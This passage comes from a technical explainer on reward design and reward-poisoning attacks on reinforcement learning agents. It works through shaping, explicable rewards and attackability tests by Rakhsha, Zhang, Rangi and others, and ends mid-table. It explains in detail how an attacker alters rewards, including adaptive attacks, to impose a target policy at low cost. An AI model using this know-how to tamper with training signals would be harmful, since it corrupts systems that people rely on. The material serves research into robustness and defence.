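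The comparison does not include the true optimum, so it does not show how much room for improvement remains. The largest of the three worlds has only 24 accessible squares, and the algorithm keeps a separate entry for every state. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that practical tasks would require function approximation, which estimates values for many similar states at once.

### Keeping an agent away from actions that someone could exploit

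In the action-hacking world, the designer uses rewards to protect the agent from an adversary who may be able to take over certain actions once the agent is in use and send it to a bad state. The designer aims to train the agent not to rely on those actions, so that the adversary has nothing to take over.

The three goals, G1, G2 and G3, have rewards of 50, 10 and 5. Every other step has a reward of −1. An adversary could exploit the action that leads to G1, so the designer forbids it. The agent can reach G1 only by luck, because when it tries to go right from the square next to the start, it has a 20 per cent chance of moving up instead.

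Constrain and Optimize sends the agent to G3, the least valuable goal. Banihashem and colleagues explain that the designer then mainly has to make up for the difference between G3 and G2, which takes a smaller change to the rewards than getting the agent to go to G2. This is probably because an agent heading for G2 sometimes ends up near G1, where the designer has to make it turn down a reward of 50. Avoiding that situation reduces the objective from 14.96 to 3.82.

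The simulation measures the cost of keeping a planning agent away from G1, assuming the designer has already identified the vulnerable action. It does not include an actual hack. The protection also applies only on the agent's normal path. An admissible policy may take forbidden actions in states the agent would not normally reach, so if an accident or an adversary pushed the agent into such a state, the agent could take a forbidden action there.

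The designer must also know the environment's transition probabilities, and the agent must plan with the same ones. If their models differ, the designer may misjudge how much time the agent expects to spend in each state and therefore miscalculate the rewards needed for the margin. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal who has to infer the agent's model of the environment before setting suitable incentives. Banihashem and colleagues give their agent the correct transitions from the start, and it does no learning, so their experiments do not test whether an agent that learns by trial and error would stay within ε of the best policy.

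## What else does a teacher need from a reward?

A reward can make the right policy optimal and still be hard to learn from. For example, in a corridor with a goal at one end, the reward might be 10 for the action that reaches the goal and zero for every other action. An agent that learns by trial and error gets no feedback until it happens to reach the goal, and even then it cannot easily tell which of its earlier actions helped. The planning agents in the earlier sections avoid this problem because they work out the best policy before they move.

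People may also need to understand the reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) gives the examples of educational games, where the learner is a person, and rewards that someone has to check for tampering. A few rewards in sensible places are easier to check than a different number for every state and action.

### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

Potential-based shaping, which Ma and colleagues compared with their attack, gives the agent earlier feedback. With Φ(*s*) for the potential that the teacher assigns to state *s*, the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* becomes

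$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Add up the extra rewards along any path *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, …, discounting as usual:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]+\dots=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains. If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of 0, or a term for it remains too. The total depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Every Q-value in state *s* therefore falls by Φ(*s*), and the gaps between actions stay the same.

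Shaping can therefore neither create nor remove a margin, which is why the agent in the two-state world kept choosing to stay. The smallest change to the reward that makes a new target policy optimal by a margin never includes shaping, because shaping would make the change larger without affecting any gap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove that these are the only safe additions for a teacher who knows nothing more about the environment. Any other addition makes a bad policy optimal in some environment. They trace several well-known failures to bonuses that did not come from a potential. In one, reported by Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the same bonus on every lap. Without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop must add up to zero (Brown University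 lecture slides, 2024), so a bonus for each step towards the goal requires an equal penalty for each step back.

The best potential for fast learning is the optimal value of each state, meaning the Q-value of its best action under the original reward. The shaped reward for an action, averaged over the possible next states, is then the action's Q-value minus the state's optimal value, so it is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. Suppose the agent in the corridor is ten moves from the final action and γ is 0.95. Moving towards the goal has a Q-value of 10 × 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 5.99. Stepping back first wastes two moves and has a Q-value of 5.40. The original reward for either step is 0, but the shaped reward for stepping back is −0.58, so the agent learns of its mistake at once. Ma and colleagues' potential of 10 was the optimal value of both their states, which is why value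 iteration settled after one round.

To calculate these potentials, however, the teacher must already have solved the task. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values include the potentials makes exactly the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. Using the optimal values as potentials therefore gives the learner most of the answer at the start. The resulting reward is also hard to interpret because nearly every state has its own numbers.

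### A few rewards in the right places

Devidze's alternative, first published in 2021 with Radanovic, Kamalaruban and Singla, is called explicable reward design. It starts from an original reward that is zero everywhere except in the goal states. The teacher picks one or more target policies that are optimal under this reward and looks for a new reward that satisfies

$$Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))\ \ge\ Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\bar\delta(s)$$

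for each target policy π, every state *s* and every action *a* that was not originally optimal there. The margin δ̄(*s*) is the smallest gap in original Q-values between an optimal action and any other action in that state. These inequalities resemble the neighbour constraints for a single target policy, but here the margin varies from state to state. They ensure that any policy that is optimal under the new reward was also optimal under the original one. Some of the originally optimal policies may drop out, whereas shaping keeps them all.

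A second constraint allows at most *B* states, apart from the goal states, to have a non-zero reward, and no reward may exceed a fixed size. The teacher counts states instead of measuring the Euclidean length of the change so that someone can read the reward.

Within these limits, the teacher maximises a measure of informativeness. Let δ<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the amount by which the target action beats action *a* if the agent counts only the designed rewards it collects now and over the next *h* steps. Let δ̄(*s*, *a*) be the full gap under the original reward. The measure is

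$$I(R)=-\sum\max\bigl\{0,\ \bar\delta(s,a)-\delta_h(s,a)\bigr\},$$

summed over the target policies, a chosen set of horizons *h*, all states and all actions that were not originally optimal. It reaches its maximum of 0 when every gap shows up in full at every chosen horizon.

Shaping with the optimal values achieves this maximum. An agent that follows an optimal policy then expects a reward of 0 at every step, so any difference between two actions arises entirely on the first step. But being informative at short horizons requires rewards in almost every state, so the second constraint, a strict limit on the number of rewarded states, makes this impossible in most tasks. If the nearest rewarded state is ten moves away, for example, all actions look equal to an agent that counts only five steps, whatever the size of the reward.

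The margin constraint also rules out some informative rewards, such as bonuses that an agent could collect repeatedly by walking in a loop. At least one reward always remains, because the original reward always satisfies the constraint. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) point out in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed margin ε would not guarantee this, since the original reward's gaps may be smaller than ε.

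Once the teacher has decided which states may carry a reward, finding the best values is a convex problem. Choosing the states is harder, because even a world with 49 states, one of them the goal, offers about 1.7 million ways to pick five of the others. Devidze uses a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the state that improves the objective most, so picking five states requires solving only 230 convex problems. Under several assumptions about the informativeness measure, the algorithm is guaranteed to reach a certain fraction of the optimum for a slightly modified objective, but that fraction can be small.

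### Four rooms

Devidze tested these rewards in a seven-by-seven grid divided into four rooms. The agent gets a reward of 10 for taking the action "right" in the goal square, and each of its actions has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by another. The discount factor is 0.95. The agent uses standard Q-learning, which updates its estimates of the Q-values after every step. The table shows how many episodes of at most 50 steps it needed to reach a given share of the best expected reward, measured under the original reward and averaged over 40 runs.

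| Reward | States with a reward | Informativeness | Episodes to 25% | To 75% | To 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.156 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made bonuses in five states | 6 | −0.112 | 1,010 | Never | Never |
| Explicable, same five states | 6 | −0.107 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| Explicable, algorithm picks three states | 4 | −0.084 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| Explicable, algorithm picks five states | 6 | −0.071 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
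| Explicable, no limit on states | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
| Shaping with values from the hand-made reward | 49 | −0.080 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
| Shaping with the optimal values | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

The hand-made reward gave 1 for the right action and −1 for the others at the four doorways and in the centre of one room. An agent can step through a doorway, come back and collect the bonus again. Ignoring the random moves, doing this forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3, which is more than reaching the goal. Explicable design removed this fault while keeping the same five states, but the agent still needed 14,252 episodes to reach 95 per cent. When the algorithm chose the five states itself, the agent needed 822, about 25 times fewer than with the original reward.

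Among the rewards that use only a few states and keep the right policy optimal, the agent reached the 95 per cent level faster with those that had higher informativeness. The measure is less reliable for comparing different kinds of reward. Two rewards in the table have the maximum informativeness of 0, yet the agent took 90 episodes with one and 15 with the other. Shaping with values from the hand-made reward scored lower than the explicable reward with five chosen states, but led to much faster learning.

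In a second task, which has a continuous state, the agent moves along a line and must pick up a key near one end before reaching a goal at the other. Devidze divided the line into 20 segments, designed rewards for that simplified version and used them in the original task. The agent failed to learn from the original reward but learned from the designed ones, including one that gave rewards in only five of the simplified states besides the goal. That reward included a large bonus for picking up the key.

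Devidze also bounds the loss caused by simplifying a task in this way, but the bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum reward of 10, a mismatch of 0.001 in the transition probabilities adds 38 to the bound, although the goal is worth only 10. The experiment gives better evidence than the theorem does that the method still works with a rough model.

### Redesigning the reward during training

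The rewards described so far stay fixed while the agent learns. But a beginner may need help finding the first doorway, while a more advanced learner may go wrong only in the last room. Devidze and colleagues therefore let the teacher observe the learner's policy and redesign the reward as the policy changes.

Ideally, the teacher would choose the reward that leads to the best policy after the learner's next update, as judged by the original reward. Testing every candidate reward this way would mean simulating the learner each time. Devidze and colleagues instead work out what happens for a simple learner that shifts its action probabilities by one small step in the direction that increases its reward. To a first approximation, the improvement depends on

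$$I(R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^{L}(s)\,\mu^{T}(s)\,\pi_L(a\mid s)^2\,\bigl[Q^{T}(s,a)-Q^{T}(s,L)\bigr]\bigl[R(s,a)-R(s,L)\bigr].$$

Here *L* is the learner and *T* is the target policy. The Q-values are calculated with the original reward, for an agent that follows the target policy after the given action. Writing *L* in place of an action means averaging over the learner's choices. The first bracket is positive if an action is better than the learner's average, and the second is positive if the designed reward for it is above average. The sum is large when good actions get higher designed rewards than bad ones, especially in states that both policies visit and for actions the learner often takes.

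Suppose a problem has one state and three actions, with original rewards of 5, 4 and 1, and the learner starts by picking each action equally often. Its average original reward is 3.33, so the teacher gives the highest permitted reward to the first two actions, which are above that average, and the lowest to the third. A learner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, choosing at random between ties, then drops the third action. Its average original reward rises to 4.5, which puts the second action below average, so the teacher lowers that action's reward too, and after two rounds the learner picks only the best action.

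Devidze and colleagues prove that this kind of learner reaches the target policy in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions. The proof also requires the teacher to keep an action's reward low after the learner drops it. The formula doesn't ensure this, because the action's probability is then zero and the formula no longer depends on its reward. The theorem doesn't show an advantage for adaptive rewards, since a fixed reward of 1 for the target actions and −1 for all others would teach this learner in one round.

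The case for adapting the reward comes from experiments in which the teacher had less freedom. In a version of the four-room world, the reward for each action had to be the same throughout each of nine blocks of squares, with a separate value at the goal. The rewards also had to keep the target policy optimal by at least the original Q-value gaps. Devidze and colleagues compared the adaptive reward with the original, with the earlier explicable design and with a reward that met the constraints but ignored informativeness. Agents learned fastest from the adaptive reward. The advantage was larger for a group of five learners with different bad habits, such as choosing wrong actions half the time at particular doorways. Results were similar in a version of the key task that replaced the line with a chain of separate states.

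A changing reward could also make learning unstable, because it keeps changing what the learner is trying to maximise. Devidze and colleagues acknowledge that they have little theory about this. In their main experiments, the teacher could update the reward every 5 episodes and the learner its policy every 2. Waiting 100 episodes between reward updates made the results less variable without making them worse overall, so the teacher may not need to update the reward very often.

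### How much margin an imperfect agent needs

A reward that is easy to read may keep the right policy optimal but leave little room for the agent's mistakes. In Devidze's four-room world, the smallest Q-value gap is 0.0009 under the original reward and no larger under the explicable reward with five chosen states. With a gap that small, the worst-case rule in the first section guarantees that the policy stays optimal only if reward errors are below about 0.00002. With no limit on the number of chosen states, the smallest gap rises to 1.5.

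The margin required depends on how the agent errs. For Banihashem and colleagues' agent, the margin only has to match the shortfall in score that the agent tolerates. Wu and colleagues' agent needs a different calculation because it gets a bonus for randomness, equal to τ times the entropy of its occupancy measure. This entropy is zero when the agent stays in one state and always takes the same action, and reaches its maximum of ln(|S||A|) when the agent spreads its time evenly over all state-action pairs.

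The effect of τ follows from two inequalities. The agent gives up score only in exchange for a larger bonus, so its score is at most τ ln(|S||A|) below the best. Its occupancy measure is also a weighted average of those of deterministic policies. If the target policy leads all the others by a score margin of ε, and those others have a total weight of *w*, the agent loses at least *w*ε. Together these give

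$$w\ \le\ \frac{\tau\,\ln(|S||A|)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If no policy gives the designer a negative payoff, the designer loses at most a fraction *w* of what an exact optimiser would deliver. An agent with twice the τ needs twice the margin for the same guarantee. Wu and colleagues state a bound that also grows with τ/ε. (Their printed constant uses ln(|S||A|(1 − γ)), which cannot be right in general. With one state, two actions and γ = 0.5 it is zero, yet such an agent still makes mistakes.)

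The bound requires a larger margin than is usually necessary. With one state and two actions, the agent picks the worse action with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>ε/τ</sup>). To keep this below 1 per cent, the designer needs a margin of about 4.6τ, whereas the bound gives 69τ.

A larger margin does not help an agent that cannot look far enough ahead. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010; cited in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, 2023) treats reward design as a way to compensate for an agent's limits. In the corridor, multiplying the goal's reward by 1,000 multiplies every Q-value gap by 1,000. But an agent that is ten moves from the goal and looks only five steps ahead still expects a reward of 0 in either direction, so the teacher has to place a reward within those five steps.

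## What does it cost to impose a policy on an agent that is still learning, and when is it impossible?

A planning agent receives its rewards once, so a designer only has to change them once. A learning agent receives a reward after every action, often from users' clicks or ratings, and an attacker has to change those rewards as they arrive. The design cost is then the total change over training, which would grow in proportion to the length of training if the attacker had to alter every reward. Making the target policy optimal by a margin can keep this total much lower, but for some target policies every attack requires a large total change.

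### How a margin makes tampering cheap

In the two-state world, the agent earns a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving. The smallest change that makes a planning agent always move, with a Q-value margin of 1, is to swap these two rewards. Against a learning agent, the same attack would change the reward by 1 at every step, whatever the agent did, for a total change of a million over a million steps.

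If the attacker instead leaves the reward for moving at 0 and lowers the reward for staying from 1 to −1, each stay costs the attacker 2 and each move costs nothing. The total cost then depends on how often the agent stays.

A no-regret learner stays less and less often. Its regret is the total reward it has missed by not following the best policy from the start. Under the changed rewards, always moving earns 0 and each stay loses 1, so the regret equals the number of stays. If the regret after *T* steps is √*T*, the agent stays 1,000 times in a million steps, and the attacker's cost is 2,000. In 100 million steps it stays 10,000 times and the cost is 20,000, which is only ten times higher for 100 times as much training.

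Rakhsha and colleagues prove a general version of this for ergodic environments. They measure average mismatch, which is the share of steps on which the agent's action differs from the target policy's. Suppose the agent maximises average reward and the target policy leads by a score margin of ε under the designed reward. The expected average mismatch after *T* steps is then at most

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon\,T}\Bigl(\text{expected regret}+2\lVert V\rVert_\infty\Bigr),$$

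where μ<sub>max</sub> is the largest share of time that any neighbour policy spends in the state where it differs from the target. *V* measures how much better or worse than average each state is as a starting point under the target policy, and ‖*V*‖<sub>∞</sub> is its largest absolute value.

The bound follows from the Q-value gaps. Whenever the agent leaves the target policy, it loses the Q-value gap of the action it took, which is at least ε/μ<sub>max</sub>. The sum of these losses differs from the regret by at most 2‖*V*‖<sub>∞</sub>, depending on where the agent starts and finishes. The agent therefore leaves the target policy at most (regret + 2‖*V*‖<sub>∞</sub>) · μ<sub>max</sub>/ε times.

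If the attacker changes rewards only on steps where the agent departs from the target policy, the total cost is at most the number of those steps times the largest single change. The average cost per step then goes to zero whenever the average regret does. For agents that discount later rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues replace regret with the number of steps on which the agent takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take.

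A larger margin reduces the bound on mismatch only if the regret does not grow with it. Doubling both designed rewards in the two-state world doubles the margin but also doubles what the agent loses by staying. A learner that behaves the same at any scale of reward would stay just as often, and the attacker would have to change the reward by more each time. A larger margin helps when the learner's guarantee requires rewards to lie in a fixed range.

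The attacker must leave the target policy's rewards unchanged. Otherwise it keeps changing rewards after the agent has learned the target policy, and the total cost grows in proportion to *T*. The attacker therefore uses the construction behind the upper bound for planning agents, which lowers only the rewards for unwanted actions. This construction is easy to compute because each unwanted action in each state can be handled as a separate small problem.

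Rakhsha and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on their four-state chain and nine-state navigation task, with a score margin of 0.1 and 20 runs each. The attacks could change transitions as well as rewards. The agents soon followed the target policy at low cost when the attacker left both unchanged for the target actions, but the total cost grew in proportion to time when the attacker used the best attack on a planner.

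The results also depended on the type of learner. Average mismatch and average cost kept falling against UCRL, a no-regret algorithm, but levelled off against a Q-learning agent with a constant exploration rate of 0.001, because that agent kept exploring and so kept deviating from the target policy. Tampering therefore has the lowest average cost against learners that converge fully, although full convergence is normally desirable.

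### A limit on each single change

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) limit each change to a reward to at most a fixed Δ, whereas the attackers described so far could make a single change as large as necessary. The victim is a Q-learning agent that takes a random action on a fixed share of steps. The attacker knows the environment, sees the agent's current Q-values at every step and may want to control its actions only in certain target states.

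Zhang and colleagues also measure cost differently, by counting the rounds on which the agent's Q-values do not yet favour the target actions and ignoring the size of the reward changes. An attack that succeeds quickly by this measure may still have to alter rewards for as long as training continues.

A small Δ protects the agent. By the bound in the first section, changing rewards by at most Δ moves no optimal Q-value by more than Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that the Q-values this agent learns also end up within that distance of the correct ones, however the attacker varies the changes from step to step. (The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its updates shrink at a suitable rate.)

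This gives two thresholds below which attacks fail. Let the smallest lead be the smallest gap, over all states, between the original best action's Q-value and the next best. Below

$$\Delta_1=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\times\text{the smallest lead},$$

the agent eventually learns the original best policy. The other threshold, Δ<sub>2</sub>, replaces the smallest lead with the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best action in any state. Below Δ<sub>2</sub>, the attacker cannot keep the whole target policy in place, although the agent may not learn the original best policy either.

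An attack is certain to be possible above

$$\Delta_3=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\times\text{the largest shortfall in a target state}.$$

The proof uses much the same construction as Ma and colleagues' upper bound for batch learners.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds on a chain of five states with a goal at the right end. Each move earns −0.1, the goal earns 1 and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to go right, but the attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left end. The table also gives the thresholds for the two-state world, where the shortfall is 1 in both states.

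| Limit on a single change | What Zhang and colleagues guarantee | Five-state chain | Two-state world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below Δ<sub>1</sub> | The agent learns the original best policy | 0.0069 | 0.05 |
| Below Δ<sub>2</sub> | The attacker cannot maintain the target policy | 0.0069 | 0.05 |
| Above Δ<sub>3</sub> | An attack succeeds | 0.132 | 0.95 |

At γ = 0.9, Δ<sub>3</sub> is 19 times Δ<sub>2</sub> in both worlds, so the guarantees leave a wide gap. The true threshold can lie well inside that gap. In the two-state world, raising the reward for moving and lowering the reward for staying by more than 0.5 makes moving the best action, although Δ<sub>3</sub> is 0.95. In the chain, every attack Zhang and colleagues tried also worked with a limit of 0.1, which is below Δ<sub>3</sub>.

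### Fixed attacks and attacks that track the learner

The attack that proves the Δ<sub>3</sub> result is fixed, meaning that its change to the reward depends only on the state and the action. The attacker therefore has to wait for the agent to explore. If the agent explores by taking occasional random actions, it may need exponential time in the number of states to try every action in every state. For example, reaching the far end of a chain of states may require a long run of random moves in the same direction.

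An adaptive attack also takes the agent's current Q-values into account, so the attacker can use rewards to lead the agent to a target state instead of waiting for it to arrive by chance. Zhang and colleagues prove that if Δ is large enough, one such attack needs at most

$$\frac{k\,|S|\,|A|\,H}{1-x}+\frac{|A|}{1-x}\left(\frac{|A|}{x}\right)^{k}D$$

rounds before the target policy is in place for good. Here *k* is the number of target states, *x* the share of random actions, *H* the maximum length of an episode and *D* the longest expected travel time between two states for an agent that takes the best route but still explores.

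The bound grows exponentially with *k*, the number of target states. To reach a new target state, the agent may have to pass through others where it has already learned to take the target action. If that action leads away from the new state, the agent can get there only by happening to explore in the right direction. With two actions and 10 per cent exploration, each extra target state multiplies the bound's second term by 20, so five target states contribute a factor of 3.2 million. In grid worlds, the bound is polynomial in the number of states only if *k* grows no faster than the logarithm of that number.

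The result for fixed attacks is also only an upper bound, so it does not prove that every fixed attack is slow. The experiments are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran chains of 3 to 12 states with the same limit of 2 for every attack. The cost of the best fixed attack they found grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew linearly.

On the five-state chain, a fixed attack with a limit of 0.2 left the agent off target for an average of 9,430 out of 100,000 rounds. An adaptive attack with a limit of 1 reduced this to about 30 rounds, and an improved version reduced it to 13. The larger limit was very important, since adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones with a limit of 0.1. An attacker who can make only small changes cannot redirect the agent quickly, even with full knowledge of its Q-values.

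Zhang and colleagues note that a teacher could use the same methods to help an agent learn a good policy quickly. The teacher would need the same detailed view of the learner, but the owner's cooperation would make that easier to get. Δ<sub>1</sub> suggests that the owner can make the original reward harder to overturn by designing it so that good actions lead bad ones by a wide margin.

### When rewards have a floor

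The reward itself can also be bounded. For example, an attacker who wants to punish an action cannot push a five-star rating below the bottom of its scale. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that train in episodes of fixed length, with every reward between 0 and 1. The attacker must keep rewards in that range and may change them only when the agent departs from the target policy. Rangi and colleagues prove that, in some environments, no such attack can make certain target policies optimal.

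A two-step example shows what can go wrong. An agent starts in a hall and goes left or right. Going left earns 0.1 and leads to a poor room or a rich room with equal probability, while going right always leads to the rich room. The target policy's action earns 0.2 in the poor room and 1 in the rich room. The attacker wants the agent to go left.

Going left is worth 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Even if the attacker lowers the reward for going right to 0, the agent still collects 1 in the rich room, so going right is worth 1 and the best possible gap is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The attacker could also reduce the reward in the rich room, but an agent that follows the target policy ends up there in half of all episodes. The attacker would have to change the reward in each of those episodes, so the total cost would grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

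Without the floor, the attacker could make the reward for going right −0.4. Going right would then be worth 0.6, and the target policy would have a Q-value margin of 0.1. Rangi and colleagues show that when rewards have no bounds, an attacker can impose any target policy by changing only the rewards. If the learner's regret grows like √*T* over *T* episodes, the total change to the rewards grows no faster than √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Unlike Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker, this one does not need to know the original rewards or transitions.

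When rewards are bounded, an attacker who can replace the agent's actions but cannot change the rewards is also unable to impose some target policies. An attacker who can do both can impose any target policy, again at a cost of about √*T*. In the hall, such an attacker could ensure that trying to go right no longer took the agent to the rich room more often, so that choice would no longer bring higher future rewards.

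No attack of this combined kind can succeed against every learner if its total tampering, *C*, grows more slowly than √*T*. Rangi and colleagues point to an existing algorithm, BARBAR-RL, whose regret is of order √*T* + *C*². With *C* growing that slowly, the algorithm's average regret still goes to zero, so the agent cannot keep following a policy that is worse than the best by a fixed amount.

### When changing one reward changes another

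Even without a floor, an attacker may be unable to punish one action without affecting another, because many learners do not store a separate value for each state and action. A linear Markov decision process describes each state-action pair by a list of *d* numbers called features, φ(*s*, *a*). The reward is the inner product of the features with a list of weights θ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. Two pairs with similar features must therefore have similar rewards. A table with a separate reward for every pair is the special case in which each pair has its own feature.

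*When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives a test for which target policies an attacker can impose at low cost in such an environment. Training consists of *T* episodes of *H* steps, and the weights may differ from step to step. A target policy is attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow the policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than *T*. Both conditions must hold with high probability once *T* is large enough. Following the policy means taking the target action in every state that the policy visits.

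The test looks for new weights θ<sup>†</sup> that give the target policy the largest possible Q-value margin:

$$\varepsilon^*=\max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,\pi_\dagger(s))&\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\varepsilon,\\
\phi(s,\pi_\dagger(s))\cdot\theta^\dagger_h&\ =\ \phi(s,\pi_\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h,\\
\lVert\theta^\dagger_h\rVert_2&\ \le\ \sqrt d .
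\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines apply to every state *s* that the target policy may visit at step *h*, and the inequality applies to every other action *a* in that state. The target policy is attackable if and only if ε* is positive.

The inequality makes the target action better than any other action by at least the same margin in every state the target policy visits. The equality keeps the rewards for the target actions at their original values, so the attacker changes no rewards once the learner follows the target policy. The limit on the size of the weights stops the attacker from creating a margin just by using enormous rewards. Q-values are linear in the weights when the later actions are fixed, so the problem is a convex programme.

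Suppose an environment has one state, one step and one feature. The feature is 0.5 for the target action and 1 for its rival, and the true weight is 1, so the actions earn 0.5 and 1. To keep the target's reward at 0.5, the weight after the attack, θ<sup>†</sup>, must satisfy 0.5θ<sup>†</sup> = 0.5. The weight therefore stays at 1, and the rival still earns 1. The largest possible gap between the target's reward and the rival's is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the attacker cannot impose the target at low cost.

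Suppose instead that each action has its own feature. The target has features (0.5, 0), the rival has (0, 1), and both true weights are 1. The original rewards are the same as before, but the attacker can lower the rival's weight without changing the target's. The size limit is √2, so with the target's weight still at 1, the rival's can fall to −1, giving a gap of 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. Even if rewards had to stay between 0 and 1, the gap could be 0.5.

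The attacker in the one-feature world can still report any reward for the rival action, but this has little effect on a learner that estimates a single weight from all its experience. Suppose the learner has taken the target action *n* times and the rival *m* times, and fits the weight by least squares. The estimate is the sum of each feature times its reward, divided by the sum of the squared features. Without tampering, the numerator is 0.25*n* + *m*.

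The learner prefers the target only if the estimated weight is negative, since half of a positive number is less than the whole. The attacker must therefore bring the sum below zero. Changing a reward by 1 moves the sum by at most 1, so the total change must exceed 0.25*n* + *m*, whichever rewards the attacker alters. After 10,000 plays of the target action, the attacker must have changed the rewards by more than 2,500 in total. The required change grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

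### Why the sign of the margin decides

If ε* is positive, the earlier regret argument applies. The attacker leaves the rewards alone while the learner follows the target policy and uses the new weights when the learner departs from it. Each episode with a departure adds at least ε* to the learner's regret, so the number of such episodes is at most the regret divided by ε*. Each episode contains at most *H* changes of limited size, so the total cost grows no faster than the regret.

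(The programme assumes that an agent returns to the target policy after a departure, and requires no margin in states that the target policy never visits. The printed proof does not check whether the learner could find something better to do in those states.)

The proof of the other direction assumes that ε* is negative but that an attack still succeeds with total tampering that grows more slowly than *T*. The learner is LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q-values by least squares and adds a bonus to uncertain estimates. Because the attack succeeds, the learner follows the target policy in nearly every episode, so it takes each target action a number of times proportional to *T*. The average effect of the tampering on the Q-value estimates for these actions therefore goes to zero. By induction backwards from the last step, the learner's Q-values for the target actions approach their true values.

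The attacker can then have a lasting influence only in directions of feature space that the target actions do not cover, and the one-feature world has no such direction. The general proof constructs weights by combining the true weights in the covered directions with the attacker's influence in the others. Because the learner chose the target actions, these weights must, in the limit, make those actions at least as good as the alternatives. The weights also leave the target rewards unchanged and meet the size limit. They would therefore satisfy the programme with a gap of at least zero, which contradicts the assumption that ε* is negative.

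The argument for ε* = 0 is much shorter and covers only attacks of the kind the programme describes. If such an attack made the target strictly best, it would produce a positive gap, which contradicts ε* = 0.

The negative result is also narrower than the word "robust" may suggest. A target policy counts as attackable only if an attacker can impose it on every no-regret learner, so a single learner that resists makes the policy unattackable. The proof uses a version of LSVI-UCB with much stronger regularisation, which pulls its estimates towards zero. The regularisation parameter is usually 1, but here it grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The paper proves that the average regret of this version still vanishes. An attacker might still find a low-cost attack on another learner in the same environment.

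### Lists of permitted actions and earlier results

The test also works for an attacker who permits several actions in each state, as in admissible policy teaching. The programme then chooses the permitted policy with the largest margin, and requires a gap only over actions that are not permitted. All the permitted policies must visit the same states.

Without that condition, the attack can fail. Suppose two actions are permitted in the first state, and the attacker has found suitable rewards for a policy that uses one of them. The programme does not require this action to beat the other permitted one, so the learner may choose the other and reach a state that the policy never visits. The attacker may have no way to enforce a permitted action there. When candidate policies visit different states, the attacker has to run the test separately for each policy, and there may be a great many policies.

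Several earlier results are special cases of the programme. With one step per episode, the problem becomes a linear bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between actions whose rewards depend on shared features. For this case, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* recovers the condition that Wang, Xu and Wang proved in 2022. Earlier work on ordinary bandits had shown that tampering could make standard algorithms settle on a poor action, and Rangi and colleagues found bounded rewards harder to attack in that setting too. Balasubramanian and colleagues later showed that some combinatorial bandits, where the agent chooses a set of actions at once, are robust.

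The Rangi result for longer episodes is also consistent with this. In their example, episodes have two steps, no reward attack can impose the target policy, and ε* is −0.1.

The link to Zhang and colleagues' threshold is less exact. If a limit Δ on each single change replaces the limit on the weights, the 2026 paper gives the margin as

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{2}{1+\gamma}\,(\Delta-\Delta_3),$$

which is positive exactly when Δ is above Δ<sub>3</sub>. This is the margin that Zhang and colleagues' own attack produces. But their attack also changes the rewards for target actions, which the programme forbids. In the two-state world, an attacker who can only lower the reward for staying gets a margin of Δ − 1. A limit of 0.97 is above Δ<sub>3</sub>, yet that attacker still cannot make moving the best action.

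### Three control tasks

Real tasks rarely have known linear features, so the experiments first trained a neural network to find some. The tasks were three standard simulations. In Mountain-Car, the agent normally drives a car up a hill, but the target policy drives it up the opposite hill. In Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional robot normally learns to run forwards, but the target policy makes it run backwards. In Pendulum, the agent normally balances a pendulum upright, but the target policy holds it out to the right at 90 degrees.

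Training the network involves chance, so each run produced a different linear version of the same task. The test classified some versions as vulnerable and others as robust. For every task, the experiments ran 100 versions of each kind for up to 20,000 episodes each, and recorded whether the total tampering levelled off and whether the learner adopted the target policy. The table shows how often each prediction was correct.

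| Task | Vulnerable: tampering levelled off | Vulnerable: learner adopted target | Robust: tampering did not level off | Robust: learner did not adopt target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
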